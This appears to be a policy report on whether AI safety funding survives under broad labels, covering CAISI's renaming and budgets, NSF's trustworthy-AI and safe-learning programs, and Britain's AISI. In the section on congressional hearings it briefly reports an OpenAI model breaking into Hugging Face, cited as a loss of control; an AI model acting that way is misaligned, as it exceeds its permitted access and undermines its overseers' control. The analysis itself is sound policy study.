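Spending and damage are logarithms of dollars per person over the three years before the election. The county effect accounts for lasting differences between places, such as a coastal county's exposure to hurricanes. The year effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country, such as a recession. The coefficients *b* and *c* therefore show whether the president's party did better in a county when it received unusually large amounts of relief or preparedness money.

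An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Healy and Malhotra detected no such gain from preparedness spending. The estimate for relief (*b*) was 0.454, while the estimate for preparedness (*c*) was −0.136 with a standard error of 0.104. The top of the 95 percent confidence interval for *c* is about 0.07, so any reward for preparedness was probably less than a sixth of the reward for relief.

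Yet preparedness was a much better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage during a four-year election cycle, and about $15 once they counted later years and allowed for interest and wear. The $15 is an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less, because governments tend to start with the most urgent. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

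Healy and Malhotra tried to explain this pattern and found that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness money also goes to shared purposes. Impatience explained less than one might expect, since spending in the year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters may also find it hard to appreciate that a flood was prevented.

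The result predicts that governments will underfund prevention under any label. The programs in the data already had dull names, such as "Flood Control Projects" and "Emergency Management Performance Grants", and people could support them without accepting a theory of human extinction. Calling AI safety research "trustworthy AI" would not help voters see an attack that a test had prevented. A broad label might create visible beneficiaries by adding grants for local universities or companies, but politicians would then have a reason to expand those grants without expanding the testing.

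The study has limits. Presidents did not hand out relief at random, and counties that had supported the president's party received more. Healy and Malhotra controlled for previous votes, but a president might also send money to places where he expects to gain votes. Their results concern presidents. A preliminary look at Senate elections was too imprecise to show whether members of Congress face the same incentives.

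There are also signs that prevention can become popular. California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control in 2006, with 64 percent in favor, after Hurricane Katrina had made the danger obvious. Such interest can fade quickly, as it does after disease outbreaks. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents named levees and flood defenses as one of their top two rebuilding priorities, while in mid-2008 only 2 percent of voters there named them as their top concern. (The second question allowed one answer instead of two, which exaggerates the fall.)

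Publicity may help too. In the late 1990s, the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million under a program called Project Impact, which involved local businesses and community leaders. From 1996 to 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favorable in those counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra treat this as only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. If the effect was real, local involvement probably contributed more to it than the program's name did.

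Later research challenges the idea that voters don't care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in 2022 that voters want preparedness as much as relief, and that legislators underestimate this. Both findings could be true, since people may sincerely favor preparedness when asked but forget it when they vote because nothing reminds them.

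### From an opinion to an appropriation

Polls on AI show the same gap between agreeing that a risk matters and acting on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) recounts a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that three years later, 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A legislator could conclude from those figures that voters will neither thank her for funding safety research nor punish her for neglecting it.

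Agreeing with a pollster takes no effort, and a click takes a legislator's office a few seconds. A public promise carries some risk, but an appropriation requires a committee to give a program money that another program wanted. Support can fail at any of these steps. For example, Representative Obernolte's amendment to raise CAISI's authorization never reached a vote.

Legislators also respond to some voters more than others. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) summarizes research showing that state lawmakers take cues from both constituents and national politicians, and that politically engaged partisans in their own states influence them more strongly. A message that slightly raises concern among the whole public might therefore do less than one that motivates a few thousand party activists.

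Public indifference is a smaller obstacle for a program that needs only a few appropriators behind it than for one seeking hundreds of millions, because other claimants will compete for the same money. Researchers could test how much the label matters at that larger scale by asking former appropriations staff to divide a fixed budget among real programs and varying only the AI program's name and stated purpose.

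## The US AI Safety Institute and its renaming

In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The office stayed inside NIST and kept testing AI models, so this is the closest American AI policy has come to changing only the name of a working program. But the administration changed the office's stated purpose at the same time, so the renaming is still far from a controlled test of the name's effect.

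### A new name and a new purpose

The Biden administration created the institute in 2023, the same year President Biden signed his executive order on AI. MeriTalk describes its job as leading American efforts on AI safety and trust, including by evaluating advanced models. Congress had passed no law establishing the institute, so President Trump's officials could have closed it when he revoked the executive order in January 2025. They kept it under the old name until June, then renamed it and said the new name reflected a shift toward innovation and standards.

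The office evaluated AI models under both names. As CAISI, it published a comparison of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, with leading American models. Representative Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the House bill to make CAISI permanent, said the office had "many of the same functions" under both administrations.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, from the spring of 2026, gives the fullest account of CAISI's present mission. Its opening sentence on CAISI emphasizes innovation and market dominance instead of the 2023 institute's safety and trust. The next sentence covers testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, which is where the old and new missions overlap most. Staff would also study advanced Chinese models and track AI progress in the United States and abroad.

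NIST planned to spend $11 million of the new money it wanted on rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

A supporter of the original institute could accept nearly all of the language on testing. The phrase about free speech is more likely to dilute the safety work, because a scientist who spends a month checking a chatbot for political bias has less time to check whether it would help someone make a pathogen. But the phrase applies to at most $5 million of the $16 million increase.

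A more serious worry is that NIST's budget justification never mentions a developer losing control of its own system. The threats it lists come from people who misuse AI or from foreign models. CAISI's staff could still study loss of control as part of their general testing, but they would have no explicit instruction in the budget to do so.

### The money, year by year

The office's appropriation stayed at $10 million when its name changed, according to FedScoop. The figures for NIST's whole AI program come from NIST.

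| Fiscal year | Name | President's request for the office | Appropriation for the office | NIST's whole AI program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | US AI Safety Institute | Not available | $10 million | Not available |
| 2025 | US AI Safety Institute, then CAISI from June | Not available | $10 million | $51.0 million |
| 2026 | CAISI | Not available | Up to $10 million | $56.0 million |
| 2027 | CAISI | $27 million or $28 million, depending on the document | None enacted by December 3, 2026 | $73.0 million requested |

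It is hard to judge the label's effect from the 2025 figure, because a continuing resolution funded NIST for that entire year. The fiscal 2026 law was the first regular spending bill covering NIST that Congress passed after the renaming. NIST's AI program grew by $5 million, but appropriators capped CAISI's funding at its existing level. Level funding was still a decent result, because the White House had asked Congress to cut $325 million from NIST that year, as MeriTalk reported, and House appropriators refused.

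Documents differ on CAISI's current budget. Congress allowed "up to" $10 million, while NIST told Congress that CAISI had an existing base of $11 million. NIST did not explain the difference. The extra million may have come from the general AI budget, since Congress had set a minimum of $55 million for all of NIST's AI work and NIST counts $56 million, but this is a guess. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the 2026 total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money for technology projects.

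The 2027 request also comes in two versions, both of which bring NIST's AI program to $73.0 million. Gates and Szakal measured a $17.0 million increase from the 2026 appropriation, and their slides show CAISI rising to $28 million. The formal submission first added about $0.9 million for inflation and similar costs, then requested another $16.1 million, and gave CAISI's new total as $27 million.

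NIST's request included only one program increase, for CAISI. The administration wanted to cut NIST's quantum research by $29.5 million, its biotechnology research by $20.4 million and its basic measurement science by $52.9 million. CAISI's share of NIST's AI funding would rise from about 20 percent to 37 percent, whereas critics of broad labels fear a shrinking share, a possibility the earlier break-even calculation allowed for.

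NIST planned to use the increase to create 34 jobs, including five for scientists who evaluate AI systems and two for senior specialists in offensive cyber operations. Most of the technical jobs would pay between about $144,000 and $169,000. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that people with these skills could easily earn more in the private sector. Hiring seems to be slow. In 2025, NIST's AI program had 81 positions but the equivalent of only 67 full-time staff, and it committed $38.2 million of its $51.0 million. So it may take a year or two for more funding to lead to more tests.

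The House Appropriations Committee (2026) offered CAISI up to $15 million for 2027, which is 50 percent more than the 2026 ceiling and a little over half of what the White House wanted. It also told NIST to use part of this for grants on securing AI chips and verifying where they are. Location checks could help officials detect exported chips in countries that aren't allowed to have them, but they don't test AI models. The committee didn't specify how much to spend on the grants. If NIST spent $6 million on them, CAISI would have less left for everything else than it has now. If the loan runs out, even the full $15 million would only keep CAISI at the level that Transformer calculated for 2026.

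The committee's language would permit almost any division of the money. It refers to voluntary standards, testing and evaluation for advanced AI systems, and doesn't name biological weapons or any other catastrophe. Yet the Republican-led committee still used the word "safety", putting an instruction about models that anyone can download under the heading "Open Source AI Safety". The risks it listed there, such as tampering and data leaks, are ordinary security problems.

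No Democrat on the committee voted for the bill, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*, so the $15 million doesn't represent an agreement between the parties. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on November 12. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for CAISI.

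None of these 2027 figures is law. The president signed a stopgap on September 2 that lasts until December 11, and Congress had not enacted any of the twelve regular spending bills by November 30, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (The Rio Times, 2026) reported that on December 3 Congress still had to extend the stopgap or pass the bills. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator, expected another stopgap until February or March.

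Another stopgap would probably hold CAISI at its 2026 level unless Congress made an exception. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) lists the notable exceptions the White House requested in November, which include $5 billion for missile defense and $70 million for monitoring biological threats and infectious diseases, but nothing for CAISI. If the next stopgap lasts until March 31, half the fiscal year will have passed before CAISI can expand.

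### How advocates now ask for the money

Groups that worry about catastrophe have adapted to the new name. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations sent a letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and FAR.AI, both of which work on severe risks from AI, as well as the software company Workday and a software industry association. They asked for more money so that NIST and CAISI could support "American innovation and competitiveness". They mentioned testing, interpretability, "potential risks" and protecting the public from harm, but not catastrophe, biological weapons or loss of control.

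The House subcommittee approved its bill nine days later, and CAISI did well in it. The letter may not be the reason, since the White House had already asked for a larger increase. The letter also asked Congress to increase funding for NIST's work, but the House committee would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, well below the $843.9 million they received in 2026 and slightly less than even the White House requested.

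The letter probably did no harm, and a software company might have refused to sign one about human extinction. But such wording gives appropriators no reason to protect the tests that safety groups care about most. If NIST moved money from testing for biological weapons to standards for business software, it could claim to be doing what the signatories had asked.

### Attempts to write CAISI into law

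The annual budget does not fix CAISI's duties, so any administration can change them. Obernolte wants to set them in law. He told a hearing earlier in 2026 that it was unhealthy for each new administration to start a new agency. MeriTalk traced his plan to recommendations from a bipartisan task force he helped lead in the previous Congress, when the office was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Not every Republican was put off by the word "safety", since Senator Todd Young had also backed the original Future of AI Innovation Act, which used the old name.

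Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a legal basis for its work and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorize up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice CAISI's present appropriation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

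The Great American AI Act was more ambitious. Prominent safety groups rejected this draft, by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, because it would have overridden many state laws. It would have authorized $100 million for CAISI and moved the office out of NIST but kept it in the Commerce Department. CAISI would then have licensed and overseen independent auditors of AI models. Developers of the most advanced systems would have needed a licensed auditor, but Transformer notes that they could have ignored the auditor's recommendations. Transformer also reports that the demand to override state laws left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress, and that its sponsors then tried to pass parts of it separately.

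Obernolte wanted to put the same $100 million into H.R. 9363. FedScoop and Roll Call both reported that he offered an amendment during the committee's debate and withdrew it because CAISI's needs were still unclear. Roll Call added that he called the $20 million "insufficient" for the duties CAISI would have. He also proposed removing a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire, then withdrew that proposal too.

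Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported that a procedural rule stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. In this account, the rule prevents a bill from authorizing more for an agency than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and the bill had already reached its $20 million ceiling.

FedScoop and Roll Call are more convincing on whether Obernolte offered the amendment, since they described a public session and quoted his reasons for withdrawing it. But Transformer's sources may be right about why he didn't press for a vote. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a higher figure but wanted to authorize CAISI "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", which suggests he was trying to avoid a procedural obstacle. If so, Obernolte may have offered the amendment to make a point,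 knowing that he would have to withdraw it. No label would have helped him, because the chairman and the senior Democrat already favored more money.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

Before July 2026, CAISI's supporters in Washington mostly made administrative arguments. At the earlier hearing, Obernolte said its evaluations would provide tools for the agencies that already regulate particular industries. Kratsios said CAISI should concentrate on what NIST did well, by which he meant setting standards that help businesses adopt AI. Even in June, Obernolte justified his request for $100 million by citing the length of CAISI's list of duties.

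On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face. The House Science Committee had already scheduled a hearing with Kratsios for the next day on the 2027 science budget, titled *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). Obernolte argued there that the "loss of control at OpenAI" showed how urgent CAISI's mission was. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could use more resources, this time saying that recruiting talented people for temporary tours of duty to test models "does require resources".

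A Republican legislator had publicly made an argument framed around catastrophe, using a term that NIST had left out of its own budget justification, and a senior official in a Republican administration had supported his request. This counts against the view that such language drives Republicans away. But both men already favored CAISI, and much of their argument's force came from the news. Other members of Congress might have reacted differently if an advocate had described the same danger a month earlier, before there was an incident to cite.

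The break-in changed less than it might seem. Months earlier, the administration had asked to more than double CAISI's budget and had cited testing as the reason. Obernolte had already named his figure of $100 million in June, and the incident gave him a better reason for it.

So far, CAISI has received no additional appropriation as a result of the incident. The House committee chose its $15 million figure before the disclosure, Congress has enacted no regular spending bill since, and CAISI was not among the notable exceptions that the White House requested in November. The next Congress can act on the incident, but it will be at least five months old by then.

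### What the office does and who listens

Two people familiar with CAISI's role told Transformer that it still tests and researches frontier models, as it did under President Biden, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, is its head of AI safety, a title that keeps the word dropped from the institute's name. According to Transformer, people in the field think CAISI has some of the best technical staff in Washington.

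In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he became director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall now leads the center. In May, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

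That seems inconsistent with NIST's budget request, which asked for money to publish evaluations. NIST set targets of eight reports on frontier models in 2027 with the extra money and four without it, rising to twelve and five by 2031. If Transformer is right about June, the administration was asking Congress to fund reports that it would not let CAISI release.

CAISI's unpublished tests can still help companies fix flaws, and some results on biological weapons should probably stay secret. But publications are one of the few ways outsiders can see whether CAISI is still pursuing its original aim. Without them, Congress would have to rely on what officials choose to tell it, and researchers elsewhere could not check CAISI's methods.

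Transformer also found that CAISI had little influence when the government made its most important decisions about AI models in 2026. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its technical capabilities, but the results appear to have mattered little. CAISI also had only a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

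The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with these models suggest a similar weakness. Both companies listed several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AISI, which has almost six times CAISI's funding, but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish, or concentrated on classified threats.

These claims about influence rely heavily on one article and its anonymous sources. Transformer, which published the article, argues in it for a stronger CAISI. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that also supports AI safety work. The reporting may still be accurate, and it includes evidence that doesn't fit a simple story of decline, such as reports that CAISI will have a "crucial" role in voluntary standards for AI models.

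### Did the new label save the work?

Dropping "safety" from the institute's name may have saved its team that tests for chemical, biological and cyber threats. The new administration had revoked Biden's order and wanted deep cuts across NIST, and it could plausibly have closed a small office with "AI safety" in its name. It kept the office as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and later chose it as the only NIST program to expand. The officials who reviewed that request would probably have been less receptive to a justification based on safety and trust.

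This reading credits the name with what the work alone may have achieved. Officials who wanted to know what Chinese models could do needed people able to test them, whatever the office was called. The models' growing power also gave any administration a reason to spend more. Young's support for the original institute suggests that it had some Republican defenders in Congress, although they might not have been able to stop the president from closing it.

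A less favorable reading is that the administration kept the office but reduced its influence. CAISI has a budget and good scientists, but officials removed its director within days, reportedly stopped its publications and made major decisions largely without it. None of this is visible in its appropriation. The new mission may also have made CAISI's warnings easier to ignore, because an office whose first stated purpose is to speed up innovation is in an awkward position when it wants to slow down a release.

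But there is little evidence that the label caused these problems. Burns seems to have lost his job partly because of the company he had worked for. Nobody has published a reason why the reports stopped. As for influence, the US AI Safety Institute had no legal power over AI companies or other agencies either, and depended on voluntary agreements. An administration that wanted to ignore or close it could have done so under the old name.

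The favorable reading seems stronger on money and the organization. The new name probably helped CAISI through a hostile period, though its budget has not grown yet. The less favorable reading is more accurate about the aim, but the better explanation is that no law protects CAISI's director, publications or role in decisions. H.R. 9363 would solve only part of this problem. It would make the office harder to abolish, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, told Transformer that it would mostly let CAISI do what it already does, slightly better and on a slightly larger scale.

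## Trustworthy AI at the US National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for much of the university research in the United States outside medicine. In 2023, it funded AI research through a program with a broad label, "trustworthy AI", and one with a narrower label, "safe learning-enabled systems". Both programs depended on the same annual spending bill and agency leadership, and both had grants running when NSF canceled awards in bulk in 2025. They are therefore easier to compare with each other than CAISI is with its earlier form. But they also differed in structure, and neither was framed around catastrophe.

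### How "trustworthy" got into the law

In March 2020, three Democrats and three Republicans in the House introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Its goal was to ensure that the United States leads the world in "trustworthy" AI, according to a summary from the House Science Committee Democrats, *H.R. 6216, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*. Congress enacted a version as part of the annual defense authorization act, which became law on January 1, 2021. Because the AI chapter was a small part of that act, the list of sponsors is better evidence of bipartisan support for the "trustworthy" label than the final vote is.

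*National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), a chapter of the United States Code, sets four purposes: to ensure American leadership in AI research, to lead the world in developing and using trustworthy AI, to prepare workers, and to coordinate the work of federal agencies. A legislator who cared only about competing with China could support all four.

The chapter defines "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "community college", but not "trustworthy". The best guide to the term's scope is a passage requiring the government's strategic plan for AI to support research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". Safety is one of six named subjects. The law also requires an advisory committee to follow progress toward artificial general intelligence, so its drafters had thought about very advanced systems, but it has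 no separate provision for studying their dangers. Like the umbrella terms that Rip and Voß describe, "trustworthy" left the choice of research to whoever awarded the grants.

The Act lets agencies fund AI research institutes if Congress appropriates the money. An institute can work on one sector, such as health or farming, or on a general problem, such as "trustworthiness". Its first award lasts five years, and it can apply for five more.

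### An institute for trustworthy AI

In May 2023, the University of Maryland (2023) announced that it would lead the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) with a $20 million award funded by NSF and NIST. The university's partners are George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University.

HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record, includes the project's abstract. The researchers planned four lines of work:

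- involving communities in the design of AI systems, so that the systems reflect their values
- building algorithms and tools that make AI more transparent and robust
- measuring how well people understand AI systems and what they think of them
- studying how institutions govern data and technology

The abstract warns of harm to communities that have no part in developing AI, and of slower adoption if people don't trust it. It doesn't mention weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophe. The work on transparency and robustness overlaps with safety research. Ventsias (2026) reports that in August 2026 the institute gave just over $515,000 to five similar projects, whose aims include making autonomous drones safer, measuring how people express trust in AI, and helping local governments with AI policy.

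Little of the $20 million therefore seems to concern severe risk. The institute is doing roughly what it proposed, so this isn't dilution. But it is a clear case of a broad label under which almost no money goes to the aim AI safety advocates care about, as critics of the fourth premise predict.

### A narrower program

NSF published the call for proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in February 2023. A learning-enabled system is any system with a machine-learning component, such as a chatbot or a self-driving car. NSF's partners were Good Ventures, a private foundation, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program and listed it under potential risks from advanced AI. NSF planned to spend $20 million over fiscal 2023 and 2024 on about nine awards a year. If that total included the grant, a private donor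 worried about advanced AI paid for a quarter of the program.

The call was much stricter than the 2020 Act. Applicants had to:

1. say in plain English what safety meant for their system, and why the system needed it
2. list the conditions under which the system would be safe
3. provide a method for establishing how far it met that standard
4. test the method in simulations, prototypes and real systems

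NSF returned proposals without review if they lacked a required section, and it excluded projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. A researcher could not just add the word "safe" to an existing project, as laboratories had done with "nanotechnology". NSF also excluded work on defending systems against attackers, which ruled out some research that safety advocates would want.

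A program can evidently be narrow without being alarming. The call never mentioned extinction or weapons, but it warned of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives" and invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of models, which are both close to the concerns of alignment researchers.

In its first round, NSF gave $10.9 million to 11 projects. At least six concerned robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous machines. A team at Princeton planned software that would watch a robot or self-driving car and intervene when necessary. Researchers at the University of Virginia wanted to generate rare traffic situations in which driving software fails, then use them to improve it. Only two project summaries explicitly concerned systems that generate text or other content. In one, Harvard researchers sought mathematical assurances that systems like ChatGPT would not stray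 from their intended behavior in the near or long term. In the other, a team from UCLA and the University of Illinois hoped to align AI with human values and also to prevent bias and discrimination.

Even with strict rules and a donor's money, most of the research did not focus on the most advanced AI. The demand for rigorous evidence probably favored robotics and control engineering, where researchers already had methods for proving that a machine would stay within safe limits.

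Still, more of this money went to relevant work than at the trustworthy-AI institute. Awards averaged about $1 million, so the two projects on generative AI would have received about $2 million if they were typical. The institute would have to spend a tenth of its $20 million on similar work to match that. Including general methods, such as a University of Wisconsin project on detecting inputs unlike anything in a model's training data, widens the gap.

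The second deadline passed in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the program. It does not appear to have renewed the call, which was designed to cover only two fiscal years. Some of the research continues. GrantEngine, a website that lists grants, describes an award from the partnership between NSF and Open Philanthropy that runs until July 2027. That project tests its methods on small autonomous cars.

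### The terminations of 2025

In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz published a report on NSF grants that he thought promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The report had an appendix of keywords. After President Trump took office, NSF staff screened active grants with a list that closely matched this appendix, according to news reports cited in *Science under Threat?* (2026), a paper on economics research.

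NSF began canceling grants on April 18, 2025. In *Updates on Priorities* (2025), it said that the awards no longer matched its priorities, and gave DEI, environmental justice and misinformation as examples of what it had cut. It refused to consider appeals. It also told applicants that there was "not a list of words" to avoid. This advice was about new proposals, while the February screening looked at existing grants, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the news reports. Several people told Nextgov/FCW that the Department of Government Efficiency, whose officials had arrived at NSF four days before the cancellations began, was behind them (*NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*, 2025).

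The first cuts came quickly. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated 1,041 grants that NSF terminated in April, all but two of them on just two days. Education research lost 416 grants. Computer science lost 85, or about 8 percent of the total, with a combined value of $44.6 million. By May 21, the total had reached 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. (COSSA is an association that lobbies for social science.)

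The losses were smaller than $1.4 billion because researchers had already spent part of the money and a court later restored some grants. *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) put the unspent value of grants still terminated in June 2026 at $762.46 million.

After researchers at the University of California sued, a federal judge ordered NSF on June 23, 2025, to reinstate the grants it had terminated by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards within a week. The order covered only researchers at that university, so it did not help those elsewhere who had lost identical grants through the same form letter.

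The dispute continued into 2026. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports that in April NSF suspended 18 grants to Berkeley researchers, claiming they hadn't properly disclosed foreign funding, though the researchers said they had received none. Two of the grants were among those the court had restored. The 18 grants covered a wide range of subjects, so NSF probably suspended them because of the university, not the wording of the proposals. In May, NSF terminated a grant outright for the first time since 2025, and that one did appear to concern diversity.

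### Did the vocabulary matter?

NSF terminated research on fairness in AI. The Daily Record's *'I was shocked and saddened'* (2025) mentions a computer scientist studying how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, and others helping people detect deepfakes. NSF also terminated a grant on AI literacy, according to The Spokesman-Review. Its recipient, Casey Fiesler, told The New York Times that she suspected the word "misinformation" in her abstract was the reason (*National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards*, 2025).

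It is harder to say whether the words "trustworthy", "responsible" or "fair" put a grant at risk. There seems to be no published count of terminations by these words, and such a count would not be enough anyway. If NSF terminated 20 grants with "trustworthy" in the abstract, that would be alarming if 40 such grants existed and unremarkable if there were 2,000. The useful figure is a relative risk:

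**relative risk = share of grants with the word that NSF terminated ÷ share of grants without it that NSF terminated**

Anyone could use NSF's public award database and the lists of terminations to calculate whether grants with the word "trustworthy" were more likely to lose their funding. The comparison should cover only computer science, because education research lost grants for other reasons. It should also separate the effect of "trustworthy" from that of words that often accompany it, such as "equity" or "marginalized", since these may have caused the terminations.

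Even those words apparently did not always lead to termination. The abstract for the institute in Maryland includes a plan to expand education for "historically marginalized and minoritized groups", the kind of language that the DEI screening targeted. Yet the award record still listed the grant as ongoing in September 2025, after the mass terminations, with $17.2 million committed. Nobody has publicly explained why NSF spared the institute, but it may have done so because AI was a priority for the administration, or because Congress had created the institutes program in law.

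Cruz's list was also a poor guide to which grants NSF would terminate. In Thimons' data, 29 of the 85 terminated computer science grants were on it.

The institute did change how it described itself. At its launch, TRAILS said it wanted AI research to address ethics, human rights and "communities whose voices have been marginalized" (*NIST Partners with NSF on New Institute for Trustworthy AI*). In July 2025, three months after the first terminations, it said it wanted to encourage "tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and "human flourishing" (TRAILS, 2025). The timing suggests that its leaders were adapting to the new administration, much as the officials who renamed CAISI had done a month earlier. They could keep the word "trustworthy" because it fits both descriptions.

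The evidence doesn't show that the word "trustworthy" itself raised or lowered a grant's risk of being cut. A broad label may still create risk indirectly, because along with projects on robustness it attracts projects on bias and misinformation, which became targets in 2025. A future administration might instead cut research on military uses of AI or on competition with China, and programs that had described their work in those terms would then be at risk.

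### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration still supported some safety research. Its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. Control research looks for ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. The plan argued that developers don't fully understand how their most advanced systems work, which makes it hard to rely on those systems in defense and other areas where lives are at stake. It recommended a research program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with help from CAISI and NSF.

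This was close to what NSF had requested in 2023 under the name "safe learning-enabled systems". The administration had removed "safety" from the name of one institute but was willing to endorse much of the same research when it was described in technical terms. That gives advocates a reason to name the research itself, since "interpretability" is narrower than "trustworthy AI" and less partisan than "AI safety".

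There is little sign that new money followed in 2026. The closest thing was a requested increase for CAISI, which Congress had not yet approved. But the administration asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by 54.7 percent in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) lists NSF's 2026 budget as $8.75 billion and the 2027 request as $3.96 billion. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion. It told NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing and encouraged research on AI's effects on society, but COSSA mentions no sum for interpretability, control or robustness.

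COSSA represents social scientists, so it might have left out a technical item. DARPA or NSF could also fund this research from existing budgets, and outsiders would find that spending hard to trace.

### Which program survived

The trustworthy-AI institute has passed all three tests so far. NSF had committed about 86 percent of the announced $20 million by September 2025. The institute was still choosing new projects in August 2026, and its research still resembles its original proposal, despite the new mission statement. The third test is almost irrelevant to someone who wants to prevent catastrophe, because the institute never aimed to do that.

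Safe Learning-Enabled Systems did worse on funding, because NSF made no visible commitment beyond the second round. The test of organization hardly applies, since the program was a call for proposals run by staff from three NSF divisions and had no institution of its own. The program kept to its aim fairly well while it had funding. All 11 of the first projects were about safety, though most concerned machines that could hurt only a few people at a time.

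The broadly labeled institute's five-year award began in 2023 and will end in May 2028, so the institute never had to ask the new administration for renewal. The narrower program reached its planned end before that administration took office. Their different outcomes are therefore not evidence that the broad label protected the institute. If NSF had given the narrow program five years and the broad one two, those outcomes might well have been reversed.

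The experience of one agency also cannot show how either label would do in normal times. The proposed cut for 2027 was so large that almost any NSF program could have lost money, whatever its name. If Congress refuses most of the cut, as it did the year before, both kinds of research will benefit because legislators defended science in general. Ross reports that new NSF grants had "slowed to a trickle" by May 2026, which hurts programs that depend on new calls for proposals but not those with money already committed.

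When the institute's award runs out, its leaders can apply for another five years under the 2020 Act. NSF will then have to decide whether to keep funding trustworthy AI, and that decision will be a better test of the broad label.

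## Britain's AI Safety Institute under two governments

NSF didn't frame either of its programs around catastrophe. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, comes much closer to that framing, because the prime minister who created it quoted a warning about human extinction when he announced it. His party lost power eight months after the launch, so AISI also shows what can happen to such a program when its sponsor leaves office.

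### From growth to safety

AISI grew out of a program with a broad label. In April 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government promised £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the general-purpose AI systems behind products like ChatGPT. The UK government's announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, presented it mainly as an investment in growth. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and AI for public services, and they cited research suggesting that wide adoption could triple national productivity growth. Safety mattered mostly because businesses and the public would not use systems they distrusted. The announcement didn't mention weapons, extinction or losing control of AI.

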